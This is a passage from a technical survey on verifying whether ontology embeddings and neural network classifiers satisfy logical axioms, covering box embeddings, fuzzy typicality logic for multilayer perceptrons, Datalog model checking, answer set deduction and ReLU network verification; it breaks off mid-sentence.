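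Roles can be represented as boxes in four dimensions. If capitalOf pairs every point of Capital with every point of Country, and locatedIn pairs every point of City with every point of Country, then the axioms ∃capitalOf.⊤ ⊑ Capital and capitalOf ⊑ locatedIn also hold. The axiom that no country has two capitals fails, because each point in Country has infinitely many capitals.

Now suppose that further training stretches Capital to [2, 4.2] × [2, 3]. The comparison 4.2 ≤ 4 fails, and the point (4.1, 2.5) lies in Capital but not in City. Every named capital may still lie in both boxes, such as Paris at (2.5, 2.5) and Canberra at (2.2, 2.8). A program that checks only named places would then miss the failure and find that every capital is a city.

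The training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, can also be close to zero when an axiom is violated. A typical loss for A ⊑ B measures how far A sticks out of B, which is 0.2 here. If the other 999 of 1,000 axioms hold, the average loss is only 0.0002. Many methods also subtract a margin before counting an error, and a margin of 0.2 would make the loss exactly zero despite the violation.

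A general axiom covers the whole domain, which here is the entire plane. Capital ⊑ City holds if only the named places count as the domain, but people train embeddings partly to make predictions about things the ontology does not yet describe. If a new capital gets the point (4.1, 2.5), the embedding will classify it as a capital but not as a city. Checking that the Capital region lies inside the City region would rule this out for every future individual.

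### Soundness, completeness and faithfulness

In *Knowledge Base Embeddings*, Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues (2024) use soundness and completeness to describe what an embedding method can represent, which differs from how the terms are used for verification tools. A method is sound if only consistent ontologies have an embedding that satisfies them, and complete if every consistent ontology has one.

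ELEm is not sound, because it represents individuals as balls, and a ball may have radius zero and contain no points. For example, an ontology which states that there are no unicorns and that Bella is a unicorn contradicts itself, but ELEm can satisfy both statements by placing an empty ball for Bella inside an empty ball for Unicorn.

An embedding method that represents relations as convex regions can be incomplete, meaning that some consistent ontologies have no embedding that satisfies them. For example, suppose an ontology states that France borders Spain, Spain borders France, each is the same country as itself, and no pair stands in both relations. The midpoint of the pairs (France, Spain) and (Spain, France) is (m, m), where m is the midpoint of the two countries' embeddings. The pairs (France, France) and (Spain, Spain) have the same midpoint. If both relations have convex regions,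 both regions contain (m, m), so they cannot be disjoint as the last axiom requires.

Faithfulness concerns what else becomes true in an embedding that satisfies an ontology. The embedding is weakly faithful if everything true in it is consistent with the ontology, and strongly faithful if everything true in it follows from the ontology. Suppose the ontology also has a class Port, about which it states nothing, and the Port box lies inside the City box. The embedding then satisfies Port ⊑ City, which is consistent with the ontology but doesn't follow from it, so the embedding is not strongly faithful.

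Strong faithfulness is desirable for general axioms but not for facts. Embeddings are often used for link prediction, which means suggesting facts missing from a database. If the ontology doesn't imply that Canberra is a capital but Canberra's point falls inside Capital, the embedding has made a useful suggestion. Lacerda and colleagues point out that an embedding strongly faithful to facts can't do this, because the only facts true in it are those the ontology already implies. Bourgaux and colleagues therefore recommend strong faithfulness for the TBox and weak faithfulness for the ABox.

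### A faithful embedding exists, at a price

Lacerda and colleagues prove that every ontology in normalised ELH has a convex embedding that is strongly faithful to both its axioms and its facts. This logic allows role inclusions r ⊑ s and class axioms of the forms A₁ ⊓ A₂ ⊑ B, ∃r.A ⊑ B and A ⊑ ∃r.B. Longer axioms can be split into these forms by introducing new class names. The logic does not allow disjointness axioms such as City ⊓ Country ⊑ ⊥, but Bourgaux and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to a logic that does.

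The proof starts from a finite interpretation in which an axiom of these forms is true exactly when the ontology entails it. Each element of that interpretation becomes a list of zeros and ones, with one coordinate for each individual name, each class, and each pair of a role and an element. Paris, for example, has a 1 in the coordinate for City. These lists are corners of a high-dimensional cube, and the region for a class is the smallest convex region that contains the corners of its members. That region contains no other corners of the cube, so the only individuals in it are members of the class.

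One dimension is not enough for this. Suppose the ontology lists Tokyo as a capital, a port and an Olympic host, Canberra only as a capital, Rotterdam only as a port and Chamonix only as an Olympic host. On a line, a convex region is an interval. Tokyo lies in all three intervals, and at least two of the other places must lie on the same side of it. If they are Canberra and Rotterdam, with Canberra nearer, then the Port interval stretches from Tokyo to Rotterdam and includes Canberra, which the ontology does not list as a port. Every other arrangement also puts some place in an interval where it does not belong. In the plane, three overlapping discs can include the right places and exclude the others.

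More classes can require more dimensions. Bourgaux and colleagues use Helly's theorem, a result about convex sets, to show that if an ontology's only axiom is that nothing belongs to all k of its classes, no convex embedding with fewer than k − 1 dimensions is strongly faithful to it. For example, if a convex embedding in the plane satisfies this axiom for four classes, some three of them also have no common member, which does not follow from the ontology.

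Checking an embedding built from cube corners takes polynomial time. Lacerda and colleagues prove that the convex regions satisfy an axiom in one of the normalised forms exactly when the finite sets of corners do, so a program need not examine the points between the corners. To check Capital ⊑ City, the program looks up the City coordinate of each corner in Capital. The axiom fails if any of these coordinates is zero.

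Axioms of the form A ⊑ ∃r.B take the most time to check, because the program must look for a partner in B for each corner in A. With n elements there are up to n² pairs to try, and checking whether r contains a given pair can mean comparing it with n² stored pairs, each with a number of coordinates proportional to the dimension d. The bound for class axioms is therefore O(d·n⁴). The bound is the same for role inclusions, and it is O(d·n³) for facts about individuals. These bounds assume a slow way of storing the regions, and a good hash table would reduce them.

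The size of the embedding is a bigger obstacle. The finite interpretation includes an element for every pair of classes, and each element needs a coordinate for every role. With 653 classes and six roles, this requires more than a million coordinates. The theorem shows that a faithful embedding exists, but not that ordinary training in a few hundred dimensions will find one.

### Axioms that popular methods only approximate

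Bourgaux and colleagues compared nine embedding methods. Only two, one based on general convex regions and one based on cones, were complete or had any of the faithfulness properties for the logics they cover, and neither had been implemented. Of the seven implemented methods, BoxEL, BoxE and ExpressivE were sound.

Some methods replace an axiom with one they can represent. For example, an ontology might state that nothing is the capital of a city (∃capitalOf.City ⊑ ⊥). ELEm, EmEL++ and ELBE approximate this by stating that there are no cities (City ⊑ ⊥). The replacement implies the original axiom, but an embedding that satisfied it would be useless.

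EmEL++ represents each role as a shift by a fixed vector, and it satisfies r ⊑ s only if r and s have the same vector. The axiom capitalOf ⊑ locatedIn then also forces locatedIn ⊑ capitalOf, so if Lyon is located in France, it is the capital of France. Shifts can also produce false facts. Suppose the Louvre is located in Paris, a city, and in France, a country. In ELEm, shifting the Louvre's ball by the locatedIn vector must put it inside both the City ball and the Country ball. These don't overlap, so the Louvre's ball has to be empty. An empty ball lies inside every region, so the embedding classifies the Louvre as both a city and a country.

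BoxEL avoids this by representing individuals as points. Xiong, Potyka and colleagues (2022) prove in *Faithful Embeddings for EL++ Knowledge Bases* that a BoxEL embedding with a loss of exactly 0 is a logical model of the ontology. But BoxEL is not complete, so training can never reach a loss of 0 for some consistent ontologies. Each role in BoxEL is a function that maps a point to a single point. If France contains both Paris and Lyon, the function for "contains" has to map France to both, which is possible only if Paris and Lyon share a point.

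Most geometric methods also limit which axioms one can test. According to *Language Models as Ontology Encoders* (2025), they work only on normalised ontologies, in which new class names stand in for parts of longer axioms. *TransBox* (2024) is designed to give every complex class expression in the logic EL++ its own region, so users can evaluate axioms in their original form.

### Violations measured in trained embeddings

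In *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026) tested seven trained methods on a small pizza ontology and on part of the Gene Ontology, which describes the functions of genes. They used a reasoner to sort candidate axioms into those the ontology entails, those that contradict it, and those it leaves undetermined. A good method should score entailed axioms highest and contradictory ones lowest.

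The table gives averages for ELEm, EmEL++ and Box²EL on the pizza ontology. Random scores would give about 50% in both columns.

| Axiom form | Pairs in which the entailed axiom beats the contradictory one | Pairs in which the contradictory axiom ties with or beats the undetermined one |
|---|---|---|
| C ⊑ D | 72% | 53% |
| C ⊓ D ⊑ E | 15% | 80% |
| C ⊑ ∃r.D | 50% | 57% |
| ∃r.C ⊑ D | 84% | 55% |
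| C ⊓ D ⊑ ⊥ | 97% | 6% |

The check works well only for disjointness axioms, and that result is based on just 11 contradictory axioms. For simple inclusions C ⊑ D, the contradictory axiom scored at least as high as the undetermined one in about half of pairs. Box²EL did better on the Gene Ontology slice, where this happened in 25% of pairs.

These figures describe the scores used to rank candidates, not whether one region lies inside another, so they don't count violated axioms. Mashkova and Hoehndorf note that even an embedding whose regions represent the ontology faithfully could rank a contradictory axiom the same as an undetermined one. They also found that mean reciprocal rank, the usual measure of ranking accuracy, is a poor guide to logical quality. TransE, which has no class regions, had the best mean reciprocal rank on simple inclusions in the pizza ontology, but it scored contradictory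 axioms at least as high as undetermined ones in 61% of pairs.

For axioms of the form C ⊓ D ⊑ E, the two ball methods, ELEm and EmEL++, did much worse than chance, ranking entailed axioms above contradictory ones in only 2% to 5% of pairs, compared with 39% for Box²EL. Mashkova and Hoehndorf traced this to the released code of the ball methods. The published loss has four terms, one of which penalises E for being too small. The released code omits that term, so the radius of E has no effect on the loss. E can then be a tiny ball in the middle of the overlap of C and D and still get a perfect score, even though nearly all of the overlap lies outside it.

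Restoring the missing term would help, but a zero loss would still not show that the axiom holds. Let C and D be the same ball of radius 1, and let E be another ball of radius 1 whose centre is 0.9 away. With a margin of zero, all four terms are zero, yet part of the overlap of C and D lies outside E. A verifier should therefore test the regions directly.

### Building the axioms into training

*BoxLitE* (Lourenço, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) prevents violations of the general axioms during training by turning each TBox axiom into linear inequalities that the solver must satisfy. For Capital ⊑ City, each lower bound of Capital must be at least that of City, and each upper bound at most that of City, so Capital cannot extend to 4.2 if City ends at 4. Facts about individuals only affect the quantity that the solver minimises, so the solver can leave Paris slightly outside the Capital box if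 that gives a better overall fit.

The method works for DL-Liteᴴ, a description logic that can express every axiom of the capital ontology except the limit of one capital per country. Lourenço and colleagues prove that every allowed solution, even one that fits the facts poorly, satisfies the TBox and is weakly faithful to it. They also prove that every consistent DL-Liteᴴ ontology has an embedding that satisfies both the TBox and the facts and is weakly faithful to the whole ontology. None of the implemented methods in the 2024 comparison offered this. Solvers satisfy inequalities only to within a small numerical tolerance, so a proof still requires comparing the final bounds exactly.

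The tests used four small datasets of family relationships, with 155 to 895 people in each. The solver took less than 30 seconds on each dataset. In link prediction, BoxLitE beat BoxE on one dataset and lost on the other three, one of them by a wide margin, even though BoxE had been trained without the TBox. Lourenço and colleagues suggest that their simpler search for good training settings may explain much of the gap.

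BoxLitE can't handle axioms of the form C ⊓ D ⊑ E, because its solver requires that the average of two allowed solutions is also allowed. In any dimension, the overlap of C and D ends at the smaller of their two upper bounds, which must not exceed the upper bound of E. Upper bounds of 1, 0 and 0 for C, D and E meet this condition, and so do 0, 1 and 0, but their average of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 does not. This is a problem only during training. Once the boxes are fixed, a program can check such an axiom as easily as Capital ⊑ City, by computing the overlap of C and D and comparing its corners with those of E.

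## How are model checking and deduction applied to a trained classifier?

A classifier produces only a score for each class, so it has no regions to compare. One can check an axiom against the classifier's outputs on many examples, or try to prove the axiom for every input the network could receive. Laura Giordano, Daniele Theseider Dupré and their colleagues have done both with multilayer perceptrons, which have only feedforward layers. This work began with *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2020), which translated a multilayer perceptron into a set of logical axioms.

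### Units as classes with degrees

A unit is one entry in the network's input, its output or the activations between them. The translation turns each unit into a fuzzy class, meaning that inputs to the network can belong to it by degrees. An input that gives a unit an activation of 0.9 belongs to that unit's class to degree 0.9.

Truth then comes in degrees too. The experiments use Gödel logic, where "and" takes the smaller of two degrees and "or" takes the larger. For "not", they use 1 − a, where a is the degree of the negated statement. If the premise of an implication has degree a and the conclusion has degree b, the implication has degree 1 when a ≤ b and degree b otherwise. The degree of C ⊑ D is the lowest degree that the implication from C to D has for any input.

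A single input can therefore reduce an axiom's degree to 0. Suppose a network gives Lyon a Capital score of 0.05, and Lyon has no parliament. The implication from 0.05 to 0 has degree 0, so the axiom "every capital has a parliament" also has degree 0, even if every real capital has one.

For this reason the group works with typicality inclusions, which logicians developed for rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly". The typical members of C are the inputs that activate unit C most strongly, provided that activation is above zero. T(C) ⊑ D means that typical Cs are Ds, and T(C) ⊑ D ≥ 0.6 means that this is true to degree 0.6 or more. If the typical Cs belong to C to degree 1, each of them must belong to D to degree 0.6 or more.

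Each class has its own typicality ranking. In an example from *A preferential interpretation of MultiLayer Perceptrons in a conditional logic with typicality* (Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues, 2024), Tom is a more typical swimmer than Bob but a less typical student.

Early versions of the logic gave typical members of C degree 1 in T(C), whatever their degree in C. If the highest degree in C was 0.8, even "typical Cs are Cs" was true only to degree 0.8. Alviano and colleagues let typical members keep their degree in C, which removes the problem. They also prove that typicality inclusions of degree 1 obey several standard rules for reasoning with exceptions. For example, if typical Cs are Ds and typical Cs are Es, then typical Cs are both. Whether this rule holds depends on the choice of logic. In Łukasiewicz logic, "and" combines degrees of 0.8 and 0.8 into 0.6, so a typical C that belongs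 to C, D and E to degree 0.8 satisfies both premises fully but not the conclusion.

### Every weight becomes an axiom

An invented output unit, Capital, has three inputs, with weights of 4 for having a parliament, 3 for having embassies and −2 for lying on the coast. It adds a constant −3 to the weighted sum, then applies the logistic function φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

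| Place | Parliament | Embassies | Coast | Sum | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Canberra | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| The Hague | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Lyon | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |

Paris and Canberra are the typical capitals. Neither is on the coast, so T(Capital) ⊑ ¬Coast is true to degree 1. The strict axiom Capital ⊑ ¬Coast has degree 0 because of The Hague, which has the Dutch parliament and embassies but is not the capital.

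The translation turns each connection into a typicality inclusion with a weight:

- T(Capital) ⊑ Parliament, weight 4
- T(Capital) ⊑ Embassies, weight 3
- T(Capital) ⊑ Coast, weight −2
- T(Capital) ⊑ ⊤, weight −3

The last line represents the constant, since everything belongs to ⊤ to degree 1. A positive weight makes a property plausible for a typical capital and a negative weight makes it implausible. Unlike Capital ⊑ City, none of these lines has to be true by itself. Together they impose one equation on every input x:

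Capital(x) = φ(4·Parliament(x) + 3·Embassies(x) − 2·Coast(x) − 3)

The network's knowledge base is the list of weighted inclusions for all units. An interpretation is φ-coherent if it satisfies the corresponding equation for every unit that has incoming connections.

### The theorem that links the two views

Alviano and colleagues prove two statements about a network and its knowledge base:

1. Run the network on any set of inputs and use the activations as degrees of membership. The resulting interpretation is φ-coherent, so it satisfies the knowledge base.
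2. Take any φ-coherent interpretation of the knowledge base. The degrees of each of its elements are activations that the network's units can have together.

The theorem requires a class name for every unit, activations between 0 and 1, and the unit's activation function as φ. If the network contains loops, its activations must also settle at fixed values for each input. The proof is short because the equation for φ-coherence is the network's equation with classes in place of units. The translation is therefore exact, but it does not simplify the network, because the knowledge base has as many axioms as the network has weights.

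The group defines entailment using interpretations large enough to contain every combination of degrees that the equations allow. For a feedforward network, these combinations cover all possible inputs, so T(C) ⊑ D follows from the knowledge base exactly when it holds for those inputs that activate C most strongly.

Testing can refute a typicality axiom that holds over all inputs. A counterexample to an ordinary axiom also refutes it for every larger set of inputs, but typicality depends on what else is in the set. If the test set contains only The Hague and Lyon, The Hague is the typical capital, and T(Capital) ⊑ ¬Coast fails. Adding Paris makes the axiom true because Paris replaces The Hague as the typical capital. A counterexample from a test set carries over to all inputs only if it activates the concept as strongly as any input can.

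### Model checking with Datalog

Bartoli, Botta and colleagues (2022), in *Model Checking Verification of MultiLayer Perceptrons in Datalog*, automated the check on a finite set of inputs using Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules. Their method rounds each activation to the nearest of the values 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, then writes one fact per input listing the rounded activations of the relevant units. The rules compute the degrees of compound classes, find the highest degree of C, mark the inputs that reach it as typical, and list the typical inputs whose degree of D is too low.

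The running time grows in proportion to the number of inputs, the length of the axiom and n. The program uses only the units that the axiom mentions, so checking a larger network takes no more computation, although running it does.

Rounding the activations changes which inputs count as typical. With exact activations, one input will often have the highest score by a tiny margin, and a claim about typical members would apply only to that input. Rounding with n = 5 turns every activation above 0.9 into 1, so hundreds of inputs can be typical.

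The main experiment concerned facial expressions. Psychologists describe these with action units, which are contractions of particular facial muscles, and have studied which units accompany which emotions. The researchers took photographs from RAF-DB, a set of almost 30,000 images labelled with emotions, and kept the 4,283 labelled only with surprise, fear, happiness or anger. They then removed some images from the larger classes and added altered copies of images in the smaller ones, which brought the total to 5,975. They used OpenFace 2.0 to measure the intensity of 17 action units in each image, and trained a network with hidden layers of 1,800, 1,200 and 600 units to predict the emotion from these 17 numbers. The network reached an F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, of 0.744 out of 1.

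The theorem does not cover this network because its hidden units can have activations above 1, and each output depends on the other outputs as well as on its own weighted sum. Model checking still works because the axioms involve only inputs and outputs. The researchers used n = 5 because people also rate action units on a five-point scale, plus zero for absence. They checked 1,194 test images. The table shows how many typical images violate each axiom, according to Alviano and colleagues.

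| Typical … | involves at least one of (unless marked "both") | ≥ 1/5 | ≥ 2/5 | ≥ 3/5 | ≥ 4/5 | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| surprise | inner brow raiser, outer brow raiser, upper lid raiser | 54 | 66 | 79 | 140 | 294 |
| surprise | inner brow raiser, upper lid raiser, lip corner depressor, lip stretcher, jaw drop | 2 | 3 | 6 | 59 | 294 |
| fear | inner brow raiser, outer brow raiser, brow lowerer, upper lid raiser | 7 | 9 | 10 | 21 | 45 |
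| fear | the same four, lip stretcher, jaw drop | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 45 |
| happiness | inner brow raiser, cheek raiser, lip corner puller, dimpler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 255 |
| happiness | cheek raiser, lip corner puller | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 255 |
| happiness | both cheek raiser and lip corner puller | 6 | 15 | 23 | 98 | 255 |
| happiness | lip corner puller | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35 | 255 |
| anger | brow lowerer, upper lid raiser, lid tightener, lip tightener | 5 | 6 | 7 | 44 | 212 |

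The lip corner puller is the muscle people use to smile. Typical happiness involves it to degree 2/5 without exception. At degree 3/5, one of 255 images is a counterexample, a face with a happiness score of 1 and a lip corner puller score of 2/5. The strict axiom, that every image with any degree of happiness involves the lip corner puller, fails even at degree 1/5.

The results for surprise are less consistent. In 54 of the 294 typical images, neither the brows nor the upper eyelids were raised to even 1/5. When the constraint includes the jaw drop and two other mouth movements instead of the outer brow raiser, only two images fail it. The check uses OpenFace's measurements rather than the photographs, so these failures may partly reflect measurement errors.

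Bartoli and colleagues also calculate a conditional probability, because a count of counterexamples does not show how far they fall short. For a typicality inclusion, this probability is the average degree of D among the typical Cs. For happiness and the lip corner puller, it is above 4/5, even though 35 images fall below that level.

### Deduction with answer sets

Rounding is needed for proofs about all inputs because entailment in fuzzy description logics with general axioms is undecidable with exact degrees. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022), in *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, round the degrees and use answer set programming. The user writes rules and constraints, and a solver searches for the combinations of facts that satisfy them, called answer sets.

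To check an axiom T(C) ⊑ D, the answer set program introduces one unnamed individual that stands for any input. One individual is enough because the logic used here has no roles. The solver chooses a rounded degree for each unit, and constraints rule out any choice where a unit's degree differs from the rounded result of its equation. From the remaining answer sets, the program selects those with the highest degree of C. The axiom follows if the degree of D is high enough in all of them. Giordano and Theseider Dupré prove that the method is sound and complete for the rounded logic.

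The first test used the MONK's problems, a 1991 benchmark about imaginary robots. Each robot has six features, such as head shape and jacket colour, encoded as 17 binary inputs. In the first problem, a robot belongs to the class if its jacket is red or its head and body have the same shape. A network with three hidden units had learned this with 100% accuracy. The solver proved in under ten seconds that the robots the network considers typical members of the class satisfy the rule. It also showed that two stricter rules do not follow, one that dropped the red-jacket option and one that excluded robots with an octagonal head and body.

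The solver could also prove statements about the hidden units:

- Robots that activate the first unit most strongly have a red jacket, or neither a round head nor a round body.
- For the second unit, they have a red jacket, or neither an octagonal head nor an octagonal body.
- For the third, they have a jacket that isn't red, or a square head or body.

The six features allow only 432 robots, so running the network on all of them would also have answered the questions about its output. The experiment shows that the encoding works, but not that deduction is needed.

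For the third MONK's problem, whose training data contained errors, the network missed some members of the class but did not misclassify any non-members. The solver proved that typical members satisfy the correct rule. For the same weights, whether typical non-members violate the rule depended on n. With n = 1, every robot with an output of up to 0.5 is a typical non-member, including the members that the network missed, so some of them satisfy the rule. With n = 5, only robots with an output of up to 0.1 are typical non-members, and the solver proved that they violate the rule.

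### How hard deduction is

*Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2023) reduces the problem to two steps. The solver first looks for an input that gives C degree 1, then (n − 1)/n, and so on down until it finds one. It then looks for an input that gives C this highest degree but makes D too low. If no such input exists, the axiom follows. This takes at most n + 1 searches.

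Each search is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. The whole task is complete for P^NP[log], the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a logarithmic number of calls to an NP solver. This makes the task at least as hard as any problem in NP, so a method that is fast in every case is very unlikely to exist.

The hardness proof builds a knowledge base from n logical clauses to decide whether the largest number of them that can be true together is even. Each clause has its own unit. Another unit, Sat, has degree k/n when k clauses are true, and a chain of further units computes whether k is even. The typical members of Sat are the assignments that make the most clauses true, so checking whether they are all "even" decides the problem.

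In tests on artificial knowledge bases with 500 to 40,000 weighted inclusions, the solver answered some queries within 30 minutes and failed on others.

### A property that passed the test and failed the proof

For deduction on faces, Alviano and colleagues trained a smaller network to separate happiness from other emotions. It had the same 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 and 25 units, all with the logistic function. It reached an F1 score of 0.831 on a set of 8,835 images. The network's knowledge base contains 2,201 weighted inclusions, 2,125 for connections and 76 for constants. Each action unit has six possible levels, so there are 6¹⁷, or about 17 trillion, possible inputs.

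The test set contained 2,651 images, of which 390 were typical cases of happiness. The researchers put two axioms to both methods.

| Typical happiness involves at least one of | Method | ≥ 1/5 | ≥ 2/5 | ≥ 3/5 | ≥ 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inner brow raiser, cheek raiser, lip corner puller, dimpler | test set | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| | deduction | proved in minutes | no answer after hours | no answer after hours | refuted in seconds |
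| cheek raiser, lip corner puller | test set | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| | deduction | proved | proved only with an added assumption | refuted | refuted |

The unanswered queries are at the middle levels, where there are many candidate counterexamples and the solver does not quickly find a real one. A counterexample at level k/5 must keep all four action units below k/5, which leaves k possible levels for each of them and six for each of the other 13. That gives about 13 billion candidates at 1/5 and about a trillion at 3/5. There are even more at 4/5, but counterexamples exist there and the solver soon finds one. In a variant without rescaling of OpenFace's measurements, the solver found the exact boundary by proving the axiom at 1/5 and refuting it at 2/5.

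Testing the second axiom at 3/5 gave the most informative result. All 390 typical happy faces in the test set had a cheek raiser or a lip corner puller of at least 3/5, but the solver found a combination of action units with both at 2/5 or less that still received the highest happiness score. The proof at 1/5 shows that the top score requires at least a trace of one of these movements, but neither has to reach 3/5.

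Both results are correct for the inputs they cover. If future photographs resemble the test set, 390 passes without a failure suggest, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.8% of typical happy faces will violate the axiom. The solver treats all combinations of muscles as equally important, even those no face could produce. Alviano and colleagues accept that the test set may be enough for a user, depending on the purpose. The counterexample matters more to someone who plans to use the network with a different camera or population, or who wants to know what it has learned to classify as happiness.

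### Ruling out meaningless inputs

Users can exclude impossible inputs by adding ordinary axioms to the knowledge base. Alviano and colleagues assumed that the nose wrinkler, the upper lip raiser and the chin raiser are incompatible with happiness, and added an axiom that sets all three to zero. This reduced the number of inputs by a factor of 216, to about 78 billion. The solver then took hours to prove the first axiom at 3/5 and the second at 2/5.

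These proofs do not cover smiling people who also wrinkle their noses. The assumption that excludes such faces comes from what people believe about happy faces, and the network may well give a high happiness score to a face that breaks it. A Datalog check could count how many typical test images meet the assumption, which would show how much of the real data the proofs cover.

The same facility can make a check pass trivially. If a user adds Capital ⊑ City to a network's knowledge base as a strict axiom and then checks that axiom, the solver discards every input for which the network violates it, so the axiom follows.

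### What rounding does to a proof

Deduction rounds the activations in every layer, so errors can build up. Suppose ten hidden units, each with an activation of 0.09, feed into an output unit with weights of 5. Their weighted sum is 4.5, and the output is 0.99. Rounded to fifths, all ten activations become 0, so the output becomes 0.5, which rounds to 2/5. An input that is typical for the real network may therefore not be typical for the rounded one, in which case the solver would ignore it.

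Alviano and colleagues prove that, for continuous activation functions, the rounded equations approach the exact ones as n grows, but they do not say how large n must be for a particular network. A property proved at n = 5 therefore holds for the rounded network but could still fail for the original. Counterexamples are easier to trust because one can check them by running the original network on the same input. Other solvers avoid this problem by working with exact weights and continuous ranges of inputs.

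### Classes without names, and relations

The translation gives every hidden unit a class name, but the name is only a label such as h1. This caused no problems in the emotion experiments because the axioms mention only action units and emotions, which already have meanings. The MONK's formulas begin to give such labels meaning by describing what activates a hidden unit most strongly, but finding meaningful features inside larger networks is a separate research problem.

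The logic is also much weaker than that of most ontologies. The general theory allows roles, but the fragment that the solvers handle does not. That fragment can express only two of the five axioms about capitals, "every capital is a city" and "nothing is both a city and a country". Even the second is awkward with degrees, because a network that gives Singapore 0.6 for City and 0.4 for Country violates it to degree 0.4. A user would probably check the weaker statement that typical cities are not countries.

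### Small networks

The network in the deduction experiment has about 1,300 times fewer weights than the one in the model-checking experiment, and large language models have billions of weights. Deduction has to consider every unit and every weight, which Alviano and colleagues say limits its scalability. They leave open whether the translation extends to other kinds of network. A larger knowledge base would not be enough for transformers, because their attention layers multiply activations by one another, while a weighted inclusion multiplies an activation by a fixed number.

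One remedy is to train a smaller network. A network with one hidden layer of eight units was almost as accurate at recognising happiness. Its knowledge base had about 150 inclusions, and the solver checked the same axioms in a few seconds, although there were still 6¹⁷ possible inputs. For a task this simple, most of the difficulty came from units the network did not need.

The two methods also work well in sequence. Model checking quickly finds the highest level at which an axiom holds on the test set, and the solver can start its search for a proof at that level.

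### Later work

The group has since extended the logic rather than the size of the networks. *Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2024), a preliminary report, adds operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". One of its examples is that young people who live in town are normally granted a loan eventually, to degree 0.8 or more. The original theorem describes a network with loops only once its activations have settled, and a temporal logic could describe how they change before that.

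In *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming*, Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2025) apply typicality to answer set programs themselves. They pair a program with a weighted knowledge base, which ranks the program's answer sets by how typical each one is of, say, a student or an employee. When there are too many answer sets to read, a user can then check what holds in the typical ones.

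## What can a solver prove about every possible input?

Verifiers that use a network's exact weights and don't round its activations can prove that the network satisfies Capital ⊑ City for infinitely many inputs at once, if someone has first restated the axiom as a condition on numbers.

### An axiom as a search for a violation

Suppose a network takes a vector x and outputs a Capital score a(x) and a City score b(x), where a score of 0 or more counts as true. For a region D of inputs, Capital ⊑ City becomes

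for every x in D, if a(x) ≥ 0 then b(x) ≥ 0.

A verifier either finds a violation, which is an x in D with a(x) ≥ 0 and b(x) < 0, or proves that none exists. The other axioms about capitals also need a score c for Country and two networks that score pairs of places, r for capitalOf and s for locatedIn.

| Axiom | A violation consists of |
|---|---|
| Every capital is a city. | x with a(x) ≥ 0 and b(x) < 0 |
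| Nothing is both a city and a country. | x with b(x) ≥ 0 and c(x) ≥ 0 |
| Whatever is the capital of something is a capital. | x and y with r(x, y) ≥ 0 and a(x) < 0 |
| Whatever is the capital of a place is located in it. | x and y with r(x, y) ≥ 0 and s(x, y) < 0 |
| No country has two capitals. | x, x′ and y with c(y) ≥ 0, r(x, y) ≥ 0 and r(x′, y) ≥ 0, where x and x′ are at least some distance apart |

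The last row needs a minimum distance because otherwise two nearly identical vectors would count as two capitals. The row also applies the network r twice in one query, which the first version of VNN-LIB could not express. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2.0, released in 2026, removes this limit and also lets a query refer to several networks.

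The axiom that every country has a capital does not fit the pattern, because a violation would be a country y with r(x, y) < 0 for every x. Confirming even one violation would therefore take a proof over all x.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Here is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero.

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
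- h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
- a = h₁ + 2h₂ − 1 (Capital)
- b = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 (City)

The check that takes the least computation finds a range for each quantity in turn. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1. So a lies between −1 and 2, and b between −0.5 and 1.5. These ranges allow a = 2 together with b = −0.5, so the check is inconclusive.

Subtracting before computing the range helps a little. If b − a were never negative, every capital would also be a city. But b − a equals 0.5 − h₂, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so this check is inconclusive too.

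Exact reasoning proves that the axiom holds for every input. A violation would need h₁ + 2h₂ ≥ 1 and h₁ + h₂ < 0.5. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives h₂ > 0.5, so the second can hold only if h₁ is below 0. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so no violation exists.

The proof is only for a threshold of 0. At 0.8, the input (0, 1) violates the axiom, because a is 1 and b is 0.5.

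Changing the constant in b from −0.5 to −0.7 breaks the axiom. The input (0.3, 0.6) then gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.6, so a = 0.2 and b = −0.1, and the network classifies this input as a capital but not as a city. Any constant below −0.5 breaks the axiom, because at (0.5, 0.5) the original network gives exactly 0 for both scores.

### How a program finds the proof

A ReLU passes its input through unchanged if the input is at least 0, and otherwise outputs 0. Once a solver has picked one of these two cases for every ReLU, the query consists only of linear inequalities, and linear programming can decide whether they have a solution.

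In the example, x₂ is never negative, so h₂ is always x₂. Only h₁ has two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then a = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and b = x₁ − 0.5. A violation needs x₁ < 0.5 and therefore x₂ > 0.5, which contradicts x₁ ≥ x₂.
- If x₁ < x₂, then a = 2x₂ − 1 and b = x₂ − 0.5. Whenever a is at least 0, so is b.

With n undecided units, a solver can face 2ⁿ combinations of cases. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver fixes the cases one at a time. When the inequalities contradict each other, it records which choices caused the conflict and never tries them together again. The verifier NeuralSAT works this way.

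Mixed-integer programming puts the choice into the inequalities themselves. It adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and requires

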